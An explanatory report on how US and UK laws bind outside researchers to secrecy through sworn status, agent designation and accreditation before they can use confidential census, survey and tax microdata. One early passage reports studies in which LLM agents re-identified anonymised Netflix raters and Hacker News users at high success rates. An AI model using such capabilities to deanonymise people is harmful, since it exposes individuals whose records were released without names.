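# Legal accreditation and sworn status binding researchers to confidentiality

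## Why laws bind outside researchers to secrecy

Statistical agencies, tax authorities and other public bodies hold detailed records about people and businesses, and in many countries an official who discloses them commits a crime. Some of the same laws also give access to researchers who don't work for the body that holds the records. The law may first require these outsiders to swear an oath or get a formal approval called accreditation, or it may treat them as members of staff. Outsiders who then disclose what the records contain face punishment. The US Census Bureau swears researchers in as temporary staff, the United Kingdom accredits them and their projects, and Australia accredits organisations. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a related problem when outsiders ask to test those models, and some of these legal arrangements might work there too.

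### Microdata, and why removing names is not enough

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses the word microdata for sets of records on individuals, households or businesses, from which agencies compile their published tables. An economist might want to know whether small manufacturers that claim a tax credit for research go on to hire more people. Published tables might give the total credit claimed in each industry and the total number of jobs, but they cannot show whether the firms that claimed the credit were the firms that hired. The economist needs each firm's tax return linked to its answers to a business survey.

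Removing names, addresses and social security numbers from a file may not make it anonymous. These identify people directly, but a combination of ordinary facts can identify someone indirectly, especially if some of those facts are rare. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population (cited in Lermen, Paleka et al., *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). The European Commission's *Microdata access* requires that files released to the general public allow neither direct nor indirect identification.

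Firms are harder to anonymize than people. *Developing synthetic microdata through machine learning for firm-level business surveys* (Cisneros, Wojan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a clothing shop in Austin, Texas, owned by a 52-year-old Hispanic woman. If a public file gives only the owner's sex, a broad industry code and the metropolitan area, the shop can't be distinguished from many others. If the file also gives the owner's race, the age of the business, and the revenue and headcount that economists want, the usual protective methods either blank out the shop's answers or distort them badly.

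Very large employers are even harder to disguise. Disneyland Resort employs about 36,000 people in Orange County, California, so its record is recognisable even without a name. Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* that adding enough random error to mask such an employer would make the region's statistics meaningless. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead leaves blank about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in its quarterly tables of jobs and wages.

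Re-identification used to take skill and patience, which protected many records in practice. AI agents have made it easier. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They drew 1,000 users at random, took two ratings from each, blurred the stars and dates, and asked an agent to find the matching record. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a hand-built matching method from 2008. The gain depended on the model, since an agent running on Claude 4.5 succeeded only 53.3% of the time, but with four ratings both agents passed 94%. Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on online profiles, at $1 to $4 per attempt. It correctly named 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and got 25 wrong. Those users had originally linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably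 easier to identify than most.

Neither team tested tax or survey records, and their results do not apply directly to them. But an agency cannot take back a file it has published, so it has to guess what tools developed over the next few years could reveal from it.

One response is to publish less, which has become policy in the United States. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from protecting their figures with statistical noise, small random changes to the numbers. Wang (2026) reported the ban for the broadcaster NPR in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. According to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a critical account from an association of data users, the agencies may now only coarsen or suppress data. Cisneros and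 colleagues had been building an artificial file of firms for public use, which seems unlikely to qualify under the order as APDU describes it. Economists depend more on access to the real records when the public files contain less.

### Why agencies promise secrecy

A manufacturer that expects its survey answers to reach a tax inspector has a reason to distort them or not respond at all. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, trace the American promise of secrecy to the late nineteenth century, when officials wanted full and accurate returns from businesses that feared regulators, tax authorities, journalists and competitors. The United Nations principles of official statistics also call for data on individual people and companies to be kept strictly confidential and used only for statistical purposes.

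Other parts of government repeatedly tried to get returns that had been promised confidentiality. In the early 1900s the Secretary of Commerce and Labor ordered the Census Bureau to open manufacturers' returns to the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated large companies. The census director refused, and the dispute went to the cabinet, which sided with him. In the 1920s a congressional committee chairman reportedly threatened to subpoena individual car makers' returns from Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, who answered that he would burn them first.

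Stubborn officials and promises without a statute behind them give confidentiality only weak protection. For the 1910 census, Congress made the secrecy of business returns law, while for the population count President Taft issued a proclamation that answering could harm nobody. During the First World War, officials used individual answers from that census to investigate and prosecute men who had failed to register for the draft, arguing that the proclamation did not have the force of law.

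Secrecy statutes have also had gaps. A provision Congress passed in 1942 lifted census secrecy for war purposes until 1947. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand the copies that a paper company had kept of its own census answers. The dissenters quoted the assurance on a Census Bureau form that "Your report is confidential and only sworn census employees will have access to it." Anderson and Seltzer report that Congress closed this gap in 1962.

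### From ban to sanction

Once a legislature has written the promise of confidentiality into law, an outsider can access the records only if the law permits it. In the United Kingdom, the economist's request for tax records goes through five legal steps.

The duty of secrecy starts with section 18 of the *Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005*, which forbids tax officials to disclose information that the tax authority, HMRC, holds in connection with its functions. In its guidance, HMRC applies the ban to requests from the police and other departments, and treats even confirming a fact that someone already knows as a disclosure.

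A legal gateway then permits one kind of disclosure that the ban would otherwise forbid. ADR UK (2024), a partnership that promotes research on public records, lists section 64 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* among the most commonly used gateways. Section 64 lets a public authority disclose information for research, subject to six conditions if the information is "personal", which under the Act includes information about companies. The records must first be processed so that they name no one and nobody is reasonably likely to work out whom they describe. A disclosure that meets the conditions breaches no duty of confidence or other restriction, although data protection law still applies. The authority does not have to use the gateway. HMRC's *Information disclosure Gateways with other government departments* calls the legislation "permissive", and the authority weighs the cost before it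 agrees.

The gateway is available only to people with a particular status, in this case accreditation. The economist, the research project and whoever prepares the data must all be accredited.

The status carries a duty of secrecy. Under section 67, the economist may not pass on tax records from which anyone could deduce a firm's identity without HMRC's consent, except to others carrying out the same research or to accredited reviewers before publication. The gateway's test is whether identification is reasonably likely, but the duty applies wherever identification is possible at all. It therefore covers records that could still identify a firm after names are removed, such as that of a dominant local employer.

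An economist who breaks the duty of confidentiality commits a crime and faces the same penalties as a tax official who leaks confidential data, up to two years in prison.

Each step depends on the others. An official who gives the economist the file commits an offence unless the gateway permits it, and secrecy law would not stop the economist from posting the file online if there were no duty of confidentiality.

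The survey half of the request can go through a different statute, the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*. Its section 39 contains the whole sequence: a ban, an exception for an "approved researcher", a declaration that the researcher must sign, and an offence. In the United States, section 9 of the census statute, reproduced in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13*, allows only sworn officers and employees to examine individual reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) explains that Congress let the Bureau take on temporary staff who swear to observe section 9, rather than creating an exception for outsiders. The American economist therefore gains access by legally becoming a member of the Bureau's staff.

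### What a contract cannot do

A signed confidentiality agreement between the economist and the tax authority would be simpler than these arrangements, but it would not lift the statutory ban on disclosure, because an agreement cannot authorize an official to break a statute.

The closest ruling concerns oaths rather than contracts. After the 1980 census, Essex County in New Jersey and the city of Denver both wanted the Census Bureau's address lists to challenge their population counts. One federal judge ordered release on condition that everyone using the list swore to keep it secret. Another also required an oath, ordered names to be removed, and let Bureau officials accompany city staff as they checked addresses. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both demands. It held that Congress could authorise such disclosures, but that courts had to follow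 the ban until it did. It added that people who had answered under a promise of confidentiality would not care about the reasons for breaking it. A private agreement is therefore unlikely to secure access to the records, since even a court order requiring an oath could not.

Without a gateway, British law allows HMRC to disclose a taxpayer's information only if the taxpayer consents. The economist could in principle write to every manufacturer in the sample to ask for consent, but those who replied would be unlikely to be a random selection.

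A contract also binds only the people who make it. If the economist emails the file to a colleague, the colleague has broken no promise. Courts in common-law countries can impose a duty of confidence on a recipient who knows that the information is confidential, but someone has to sue. A statute can bind later recipients directly if it is drafted to do so. The 2007 Act binds anyone who has received the information "directly or indirectly" from the statistics board, and section 66 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017* does much the same for most public records. Section 67, which covers tax records, is narrower. It binds the accredited recipient and the people to whom the Act allows onward disclosure, but not a stranger who picks up a leaked copy.

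The remedy for breach of contract is usually damages, which compensate the party who sues for its loss. But the firm whose figures leaked did not sign the agreement, and the agency's own loss is that some firms may answer less frankly next year, which is very hard to value in money. An injunction can stop a threatened leak but does little about one that has already happened. A prosecutor does not need to put a value on the harm. A statute can also provide for both punishment and compensation. The Congressional Research Service notes that US tax law provides both criminal penalties and civil damages for unauthorised disclosure.

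### Four ways to bind an outsider

Legal status, whatever its form, is one safeguard among several. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act* page also describes secure environments, where researchers use data they cannot take away, and checks on results before the results leave those environments.

A contract is still sensible where there is no ban to lift. For example, National Records of Scotland's *Microdata Products* include a 5% sample of census records, "effectively anonymised", that researchers download under licence. For records that identify people or firms, a legislature can make outside researchers sworn staff, as the US does, or deem them employees for the purposes of secrecy and punishment, as Canada does. It can instead accredit them, as Britain does, so that they remain outsiders but take on a statutory duty when they are approved. Or it can begin with the institution,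 as the EU does. Eurostat must first recognise a researcher's university as a research entity, which takes about four weeks, and then takes another eight to ten weeks to consider the research proposal.

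## Swearing in researchers at US statistical agencies

In the United States, the economist studying small manufacturers would apply for Special Sworn Status, which the Census Bureau gives to its unpaid, temporary staff. Section 23(c) of Title 13, the census statute, allows the Bureau to use such staff, including employees of private organisations, to help with work the statute authorises, provided they swear to observe section 9. Section 9 lets sworn staff examine individual returns, so an official can then legally open the files to the economist.

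The rest of section 9 still applies. It requires staff to use the returns only for statistics and forbids them to publish figures that identify a person or business. The economist may not look up a particular firm out of curiosity, or publish a table that lets a reader work out one firm's sales. A sworn researcher who discloses a return faces the same criminal penalties as a permanent employee.

Section 23(c) requires temporary staff to "assist the Bureau" as well as take an oath, so good research is not enough if it does nothing for the Bureau's own work. The Census Bureau tells researchers in *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) that it swears them in at its discretion to further its own agenda, and that nobody has a right to the appointment. It also gives sworn status to people who do no research, such as contractors' employees and the auditors whom federal law requires to inspect its activities.

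### The application and the benefit test

Applicants begin with the Standard Application Process, a common form and web portal for confidential data from 16 federal statistical agencies and units. Congress required it in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, and the portal opened in December 2022. Researchers previously had to follow a separate procedure at each agency, according to the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the process. A new portal replaced the original in June 2026, but Garnier (2026) reports in *One Front Door, Years in the Making* that the application did not change.

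The economist names the datasets, explains why public data cannot answer the question, lists every member of the team, and uploads a timetable and usually three to ten pages on methods. The SAP Portal's *Applicant User Guide* (2026) also requires applicants for census data to connect the tasks in the timetable to benefits for the Bureau.

At least two subject specialists then review the proposal, while other staff check it against the Bureau's policies, assess whether the results could expose anyone, and confirm that the data are available. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists seven criteria:

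- The purpose must be statistical, which rules out commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses.
- The use must comply with Title 13, the Privacy Act and the Bureau's agreements with whoever supplied the data.
- The project must benefit the Bureau's own programmes in at least one of thirteen ways.
- The researchers must use approved methods to keep respondents' identities out of the results.
- Public data must be inadequate for the question.
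- The team must be able to do the work in the time proposed, with data and facilities that the Bureau actually has.
- The project must support public trust in the Bureau.

The thirteen benefits include describing a population and improving data quality, collection methods, the classification of industries, and sampling frames (the lists from which surveys draw respondents). A finding that firms with a research tax credit hire more people would interest economists, but reviewers might not see how it benefits the Bureau. A cautious applicant would add a second study, perhaps comparing the research spending that manufacturers reported in a survey with what they reported to the tax authority. The Bureau could use any mismatch to improve its questionnaire.

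The Bureau also checks whether it received the benefits. The lead researcher reports on them every year, writes at least one working paper and one technical report, and certifies at the end what the project achieved. A researcher who could not produce a promised benefit has to explain why. Until the Bureau has the certificate, it withholds the final results and the researcher cannot return for another project.

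Special Sworn Status gives access only to the data in the approved proposal. An economist who notices during a project that the same firms also changed their export patterns needs fresh approval to study exports, even if the topic is close to the original one. The Bureau rarely agrees to widen a project and never does so more than twice.

### Clearance, oath and training

The Bureau accepts background investigation papers only after it has approved the project, because until then the applicant has not shown a need for sworn status. The applicant first submits fingerprints and a notarised document and completes online training, then fills in an online questionnaire about past addresses, foreign travel, education, jobs and references. Finally, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency interviews the applicant. It also makes the final review, after the Bureau's initial one.

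Researchers must take an oath before they get access to the Census Bureau's records. The oath is one sentence on the Bureau's form *Special Sworn Status* (2012). The researcher swears or affirms, before a notary or an authorised Bureau employee, not to disclose information from the records "to any person or persons either during or after appointment". On the same form, the researcher gives up any claim to pay, including claims by heirs. A division chief or contracting officer's representative at the Bureau also signs the form and is then responsible for the researcher's actions.

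Researchers must renew their sworn status at the start of every fiscal year and retake courses on data handling, Title 13, tax information and cybersecurity. Their duty of secrecy lasts for life, because Title 13 makes disclosure a crime for former as well as current sworn staff.

The work takes place in research data centers, secure environments that universities and Federal Reserve Banks host for the Census Bureau. The Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* reported 37 centers in February 2026, up from 33 in a count by America's DataHub Consortium (2023). Researchers use terminals with no hard drive or internet connection, and the files stay on the Bureau's servers. Handwritten notes may not leave the room. Two sworn colleagues on the same project may not discuss unreleased results over lunch, and even revealing that a particular firm is in the data counts as a disclosure.

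Before any result leaves the center, Bureau staff check that it doesn't reveal a respondent's information. The check typically takes about six weeks. These rules provide much of the protection, because they make it difficult even for a researcher who has never read section 9 closely to leak a file by accident.

### Residence, citizenship and delay

Non-citizens can obtain Special Sworn Status. The Bureau requires every applicant, citizen or not, to have lived in the United States or its territories for 36 of the past 60 months and to be affiliated with an American institution. An American professor who has just returned from four years in London therefore does not meet the residence rule.

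Applications from foreign nationals require additional processing and take longer, and the Bureau advises anyone considering a change of visa type to check first that they would remain eligible. Nobody may work on a project from overseas. If a researcher works abroad for three months or more, the Bureau suspends their sworn status when they leave, and they must reapply after returning.

The SAP Portal lists several other agencies as requiring US citizenship: the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the Federal Reserve Board, the Energy Information Administration, the tax authority's statistics division and the Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. The French student could therefore be approved for census data but be ineligible for Bureau of Economic Analysis data, even though researchers can use both in the same centers.

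The Congressional Research Service gives the expected time for approval as 12 to 24 weeks. The shorter limit applies when one agency controls the data, and the longer one when several must agree. There is no limit if an organisation outside the process has to approve, as when a state government supplied some of the records. Agencies can ask for extensions, and the clock stops while the applicant revises a proposal. NCSES publishes average review times across the participating agencies:

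| Approval needed from | Limit | Average in 2025 | Average since December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 84 days | 53 days | 75 days |
| Several agencies | 168 days | 129 days | 115 days |
| A body outside the process | None | No figure | 196 days |

On average, agencies keep within their limits. But these figures cover only the review of the application, and they leave out applications that researchers withdrew or abandoned. The background investigation comes afterwards, and the Census Bureau tells applicants to allow at least three to four months for it. If the Bureau takes its full 12 weeks to review the proposal, the economist starts work six or seven months after applying. Drafting the proposal beforehand and having the results reviewed afterwards add more time. A doctoral student with three years of funding could lose a large part of a year to this process.

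### Federal tax information

Many of the Bureau's files contain information from tax returns, which are protected by a separate secrecy law. Section 6103(j) of Title 26, the tax code, allows the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to share return information with the Bureau only for structuring the census and for related statistical work. The Bureau uses this information mainly to build and maintain sampling frames. Taking an oath under Title 13 does not expand the uses the IRS may permit, so a researcher who wants these files needs a project that also fits the tax code's purposes.

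In practice, the project's main purpose must be to help the programmes in chapter 5 of Title 13, chiefly the population census, the economic census and their related surveys. This is a stricter form of the benefit test. The researcher sets out the benefits in a Predominant Purpose Statement. The IRS and the Bureau both review the proposal, using shared criteria.

This affects far more than tax research. According to the Census Bureau, most of its data on businesses and some of its data on households and individuals contain federal tax information. Someone studying factory closures is therefore likely to need the extra approval. The economist studying the research credit would certainly need it, and could use only the tax return items that the IRS passes to the Bureau.

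Handling rules are also tighter for tax data. Researchers must log every printout containing tax information and record when it is shredded. Some experienced researchers may use other census data remotely, but projects with tax data have to stay inside a center. Everyone who works in a center takes the annual tax training, even if their own project uses no tax data, because they might see some on a neighbor's screen.

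Academic journals often ask for further analysis before they accept a paper, and by then the project may have expired. To regain access to the data, the researcher must send the Bureau the referees' comments and a statement of the new benefits it will gain from the extra work. If the project used tax data, the IRS must approve both the renewed access and the original project's final certificate.

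### Agents and licences

Title 13 covers the Census Bureau's data. Other statistical agencies rely on their own laws and on the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018. CIPSEA protects information that an agency collects under a promise of confidentiality for exclusively statistical purposes, and it allows agencies to share it with outsiders they designate as agents.

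An agent is an individual, who may be a university researcher, an employee of a private organisation, a contractor or someone working for another government body. An agency designates an agent through a contract or other written agreement with the person or, in some cases, with the person's employer. The work must be statistical and under the control of the agency's staff, and the agent must agree in writing to obey the laws that protect the agency's data. CIPSEA's limits and penalties then apply to the agent as they do to the agency's employees.

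The main difference from section 23(c) is that an agent doesn't have to swear an oath or assist the agency with its own programmes. The act requires only that the agent do statistical work under supervision. Some agencies still require applicants to show how a project will benefit the agency, and the SAP Portal lists the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics among them.

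The two routes overlap. CIPSEA's definition of an agent expressly includes a researcher with Special Sworn Status, and anyone who uses another agency's data in a research data center needs that status from the Census Bureau. A researcher who wants only health survey records may therefore have to take the census oath to use them there.

A licence, by contrast, lets researchers use the data at their own institutions. The National Center for Education Statistics, part of the Department of Education, has long lent files about students, teachers and schools in this way. Its licences are based mainly on its own confidentiality law, the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002, but like a CIPSEA agreement, they name the individual users and limit them to statistical work.

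A licence of this kind binds both the university and each person who will use the data. A senior official with the legal power to commit the university signs it with the lead researcher, and the university accepts a security plan and unannounced inspections. Each user also signs a sworn, notarised affidavit of nondisclosure. Both commitments are necessary because only individuals can go to prison, but the university controls the network, the researcher's job and the locks, and a user may have no say over who holds a key to the office. If the researcher moves to another university, the licence does not transfer, because the new employer has not agreed to its terms.

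Licensing is attractive to an agency that has many users across the country and no laboratory for them. Researchers do not have to travel, the agency does not have to pay for terminals, and the researcher's institution pays for much of the security. Licensing suits sample surveys without names better than a file of every large employer, in which a reader could easily recognise Disneyland. It also suits research that would not benefit the agency's own programmes.

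Licensing is a risk for the agency because it puts a copy of the data in someone else's building. Staff at a research data center can inspect results before they leave, whereas a licensing agency depends on the researcher to submit them. For records as sensitive as tax returns or the census, sworn staff in a controlled room are the better choice.

Remote access has weakened the case for licences. NCSES and the Department of Agriculture let approved researchers log in to a secure system remotely, so the researcher doesn't have to travel and the agency keeps the file. The education center offers both remote access and licences.

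### Numbers, and changes since January 2025

The Census Bureau's public figures on the research centers count projects and facilities, so it is hard to say how many people hold Special Sworn Status. A Bureau page last revised in April 2025 gives a total of more than 600 finished and ongoing outside projects, but that figure appears to be several years old, and a project can have one researcher or ten. Even a full count of status holders would overstate the number of researchers, because it would include contractors and auditors.

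NCSES recorded 317 applications across all the agencies through the common portal in 2025, and 1,191 in the three years since the portal opened. Some agencies stopped taking applications in 2025, but the Bureau did not. Under its published rules of June 2026, the Bureau still admits non-citizens who meet the residence test.

Four others paused all or part of their intake that year:

- The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing applications in March for lack of staff, although it went on checking results from some existing projects. The SAP Portal still listed it as closed to new applicants in June 2026, so the best-known licensing scheme was not admitting anyone.
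- The IRS's Statistics of Income Division called off its June application window.
- The Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality, which runs the national survey on drug use, paused reviews in June because it was short of staff. It planned to resume in January 2026.
- The Bureau of Labor Statistics suspended access in July to all but six datasets, citing limited resources. Those six accounted for about 80% of its applications.

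One weakness of formally making researchers into staff is that a personnel freeze can block their access, as happened at the IRS. The division brings in some outsiders through personnel agreements, and it could not start any during a freeze on human resources work. Researchers whose projects it had approved in 2024 were still waiting at the end of 2025, although nobody had questioned their research or trustworthiness.

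The Bureau of Labor Statistics went further and cancelled projects already using the suspended data, except some that used its records of fatal workplace injuries, which it allowed to continue until June 2026. Cancellation partway through an analysis is worse for a researcher than refusal at the outset, because years of work are lost. The duty of secrecy continues after access ends, so the researcher cannot tell others what the unreleased results seemed to show.

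It also became harder for researchers to complain. The National Science Foundation, which houses NCSES, stopped communicating with the public in January 2025, and NCSES suspended the newsletters, webinars and listening sessions through which it heard from applicants. The pause was due to continue into 2026.

The Census Project's *FRN on Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data* (2026) announced that the Census Bureau would take comments until September 8 on the security paperwork that it and the Bureau of Economic Analysis collect from successful applicants. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics asked for comments on similar paperwork in March and received none, according to its *Data Security Requirements for Accessing Confidential Data; Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

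The Commerce Department's June 2026 ban on statistical noise may matter more to people already in the centers. The Bureau warned in its February handbook that results for small areas often need noise before it can release them. It is unclear whether the ban covers researchers' papers, which are not official Bureau products. If it does, the Bureau would presumably have to coarsen or withhold some local results it could previously have released.

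### The complaint about benefits and delay

Economists have long complained that this system turns away good research. A study can be feasible, important and harmless to respondents and still be rejected because it doesn't benefit the Bureau. The test may also shape the research that is approved, since applicants have reason to choose questions about measurement or to add a study of data quality to a project that doesn't need one. According to the SAP Portal, writing an acceptable benefits statement "can be challenging for many researchers," and they should get help from an administrator at a research center.

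Delay and cost add to the problem. Host institutions charge access fees that vary by location, and a group of nearby universities often covers them. A researcher who wants the Bureau to link outside records on individuals to its own should expect to pay at least $25,000 per dataset. Someone at a well-funded university with a center on campus can absorb these costs and ask the administrator for advice in person. In a call for projects to widen access, America's DataHub Consortium argued that users of such data should reflect the diversity of the American public.

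Researchers who need data from several agencies may have to repeat security checks. In its instructions for the common application, the White House budget office called this duplication a burden on applicants and agencies and asked for recommendations on sharing completed checks. NCSES's *2023 SAP Annual Report* supplied them. Two years later, the NCSES report still listed simpler credentialing as a goal for 2026 and beyond.

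The Census Bureau says Title 13 obliges it to require that researchers assist with its work. Section 23(c) allows it to use temporary staff only for that purpose, so a researcher who did not assist would have no lawful reason to see the returns. The Bureau's handbook adds that the arrangement has benefited both sides and that most projects deliver the proposed benefits using the proposed methods. The Bureau offers administrators' help with drafting proposals. It commits to a decision within 12 weeks but warns that unforeseen circumstances can prolong the background investigation.

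Under Title 13, a researcher must contribute something to the Census Bureau's work, because otherwise they are an outsider reading confidential returns, which section 9 forbids. The Bureau itself set the list of thirteen kinds of benefit and the rule that researchers must promise new benefits before answering a journal's referees. Section 23(c) requires neither, so the Bureau could relax both without going to Congress. Tax data are different because the tax code restricts their use to the Bureau's own programmes.

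It is harder to judge how much good research the benefit test excludes. The portal publishes the criteria each rejected application failed to meet, so readers should be able to count how many failed the benefit test. That count would miss economists who read the thirteen criteria and decided not to apply. The Bureau's high rate of delivered benefits also omits them, since it covers only accepted projects. For the Bureau to admit research purely for its public value, Congress would have to create a legal basis for access that does not depend on the researcher working for the Bureau.

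## Accrediting researchers and projects in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, an economist can use confidential tax records without joining the tax authority's staff or helping with its programmes. Part 5, Chapter 5 of the *Digital Economy Act 2017*, known as the research power, instead requires the research to be in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, must accredit the researcher, the project and the organisation that prepares or hosts the data.

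### Which records the power covers

The *Digital Economy Act 2017* allows any body with "functions of a public nature" to release records for research, including government departments, tax authorities and councils throughout the United Kingdom. The main exception is health and adult social care. A hospital trust that only provides health services does not count as a public authority for this purpose, and a body with wider duties may not use the power for its health or adult care records. A council could release de-identified records of housing applications, but not of the home help it arranges for elderly residents. The exclusion does not cover the council's records of children in care, because the Act defines adult social care as care for people aged 18 or over.

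Anyone who wants to link school records to hospital records needs a separate legal route for the hospital records. The Authority will accredit a project that combines them, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, but other bodies may have to approve the use of the health data. The Authority has also been working with the health department and NHS England on accrediting secure environments run by the health service. Under the plan in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 8 December 2025* (2025), these environments would meet nearly the same standards as those under the 2017 Act, and the health secretary would accredit them. The plan does not cover researchers or projects.

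HMRC can de-identify the tax records itself or send them in identifiable form to an accredited processor. Either way, the Act's test covers what someone could work out by combining the records with other information.

The test depends on whether identification is "reasonably likely", and that wording has caused problems. By June 2025, concern about re-identification had delayed several projects in the Secure Research Service, the secure environment run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The Research Accreditation Panel, the committee that oversees the scheme for the Authority, discussed whether secure environments were meeting the Act's test. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes 23 June 2025* (2025), members wanted data custodians to know that they had some discretion, and wanted the risk weighed alongside every other safeguard.

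The interpretation of the test matters most for records about firms. A stranger with an internet connection could probably recognise a region's largest employer, but a trained researcher who works in a monitored system and cannot copy the file is much less likely to try. HMRC would have to remove most of the detail an economist needs if the test is whether a stranger could identify the firm, but could keep much of it if the test considers only the researcher. The Act's wording allows either reading, and the Panel leaned towards the second without settling the matter.

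### The older gateway

The economist's other route to the survey data is the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*, which lets "approved researchers" use unpublished data held by the ONS for statistical research. The 2007 Act does not cover records that only HMRC or the education department holds, a gap the 2017 Act filled.

The UK Statistics Authority has judged projects under both gateways by the same criteria since September 9, 2021, according to its *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), and researchers go through the same checks and training for either. The gateways still differ legally, because each Act has its own secrecy duty and its own offence.

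### Who decides

A processor may apply for accreditation to prepare data (linking records and removing identities), to store data and give researchers access to it, or to do both. Assessors appointed by the Authority compare its security with ISO 27001, an international standard for protecting information, and the Panel uses their advice to decide whether to accredit the processor. Accreditation lasts up to five years, with reviews during that time. National Records of Scotland, for example, is accredited to prepare data under the Act, while the Welsh service SAIL Databank is accredited both to prepare data and to give researchers access to it.

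The Panel does not vet researchers one by one. The ONS checks their qualifications and runs the training, and the Panel oversees the process.

Projects used to go to Panel members routinely. Under the terms of reference that the UK Statistics Authority published in June 2026, the secure environment where the researcher wants to work first checks the application against a tool that the Panel has approved. If the project complies, the Authority accredits it and tells the Panel afterwards. The Panel decides only those applications that need independent advice.

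The data custodian, which for tax records is HMRC, still makes its own decision, normally before the Panel considers the project. It may charge for the work, but a public body may not charge more than the work costs.

### What a researcher has to show

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) sets out the criteria now in force. An applicant needs either a degree with a significant proportion of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. The Office for National Statistics adds in its guidance that the degree should be a lower second or better, a threshold the criteria do not mention. Neither document sets a citizenship or past-residence condition.

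The applicant then takes Safe Researcher Training, a free course that ends with an assessment. It covers data security, the researcher's personal responsibility, and how to ensure that a published table does not identify anyone.

After passing, the researcher signs a declaration promising to keep the data confidential and obey the conditions of access. The declaration is much less formal than the American oath, but this does not affect the duty of secrecy, which comes from the Act.

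The researcher's name then goes on a public register, as the Act requires. A researcher with a strong reason to stay off it can ask the Authority for an exemption, but asking may delay accreditation.

Full accreditation lasts five years. To renew it, the researcher goes through another check of qualifications or experience and retakes the assessment.

People who do not yet qualify can apply for provisional accreditation, which lasts three years. A sociology student with little training in statistics might use it to start a doctorate. A fully accredited colleague at the same organisation must supervise all the student's projects and accept responsibility if the student breaks the declaration, although the Act's criminal penalties apply to whoever makes a disclosure. Peer reviewers who need to see the data before publication must meet the same conditions as researchers and cannot use the provisional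 route.

A researcher whom the Authority refuses, suspends or removes can appeal within 28 working days, but only on the grounds that the Panel departed from its procedures or that some other serious irregularity affected the assessment. The appeal committee consists of the Panel's chair, another independent member, and the chair of the National Statistician's data ethics committee. Its decision is final under the Panel's rules. Chapter 5 provides no appeal to a court, so a researcher who still objected would presumably have to seek judicial review.

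### The public-interest test

A researcher needs accreditation only once every five years, but every project needs its own. The Act says that the research must be in the public interest and leaves the Authority to decide what that means. Under the 2018 criteria, a project's primary purpose must be to do at least one of the following:

- provide evidence for public policy
- provide evidence for running public services
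- inform decisions likely to bring significant benefits to the economy, society or quality of life of people in the UK
- replicate, check or challenge existing research, including official statistics
- significantly extend understanding of social or economic trends
- improve the quality, coverage or presentation of existing research

The study of research tax credits and hiring passes the first of these tests. The British applicant does not need the extra study that the Census Bureau's benefit test encourages, because the work does not have to benefit HMRC or the ONS. A study meant mainly to help one company find customers would presumably fail the first test.

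The applicant must also show that the data suit the question and are no more than it requires, that the work is lawful and ethical, and that everyone who will use the data is named and accredited. The researcher must publish the results openly and acknowledge the data's source. A project's accreditation lasts at most five years.

When a project goes to the Panel, the secretariat sends it to three members, at least one of them independent of government. They consider its public benefit, analytical merit, feasibility, privacy risks and ethical review. All three must approve it, and they have five working days to respond. The wider Panel includes senior researchers and officials from data custodians such as HMRC and the Department for Work and Pensions. Its independent chair is Paul Boyle, the vice-chancellor of Swansea University. Members declare outside interests and stand aside where appropriate.

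### From training to first login

If the economist works at a British university and wants to use the Secure Research Service, the first step is to get an account on the ONS's online hub, which staff aim to set up within five working days. The economist must switch on two-step verification between one and 24 hours after the welcome email, then email the support team to ask them to check the economist's qualifications. After the course and the assessment, the economist signs in again, selects full accreditation and accepts the declaration.

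The project application can proceed at the same time. The economist names a coordinator, who will be responsible for the team's conduct, and chooses datasets from the service's catalogue. If the catalogue does not include the tax records, the economist attaches a form listing every variable requested and the reason for each.

The ONS then checks that the application is complete and the study feasible, its Centre for Applied Data Ethics assesses the ethics, and the data custodians decide whether to agree. Finally, the Authority accredits the project. According to the ONS, several reviewers may ask questions at any stage.

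Once the project is accredited, staff create a workspace and a user account and attach the data. The economist then phones the support desk, which gives out first login details during a two-hour window in the morning and another in the afternoon.

The economist may log in from the office or from home only if the university has a connection agreement with the service and every dataset in the project allows it. If any dataset is restricted to a safe room, the whole project must take place there. The economist may train a machine-learning model on the data but may take out only static results such as tables and charts, not the model file.

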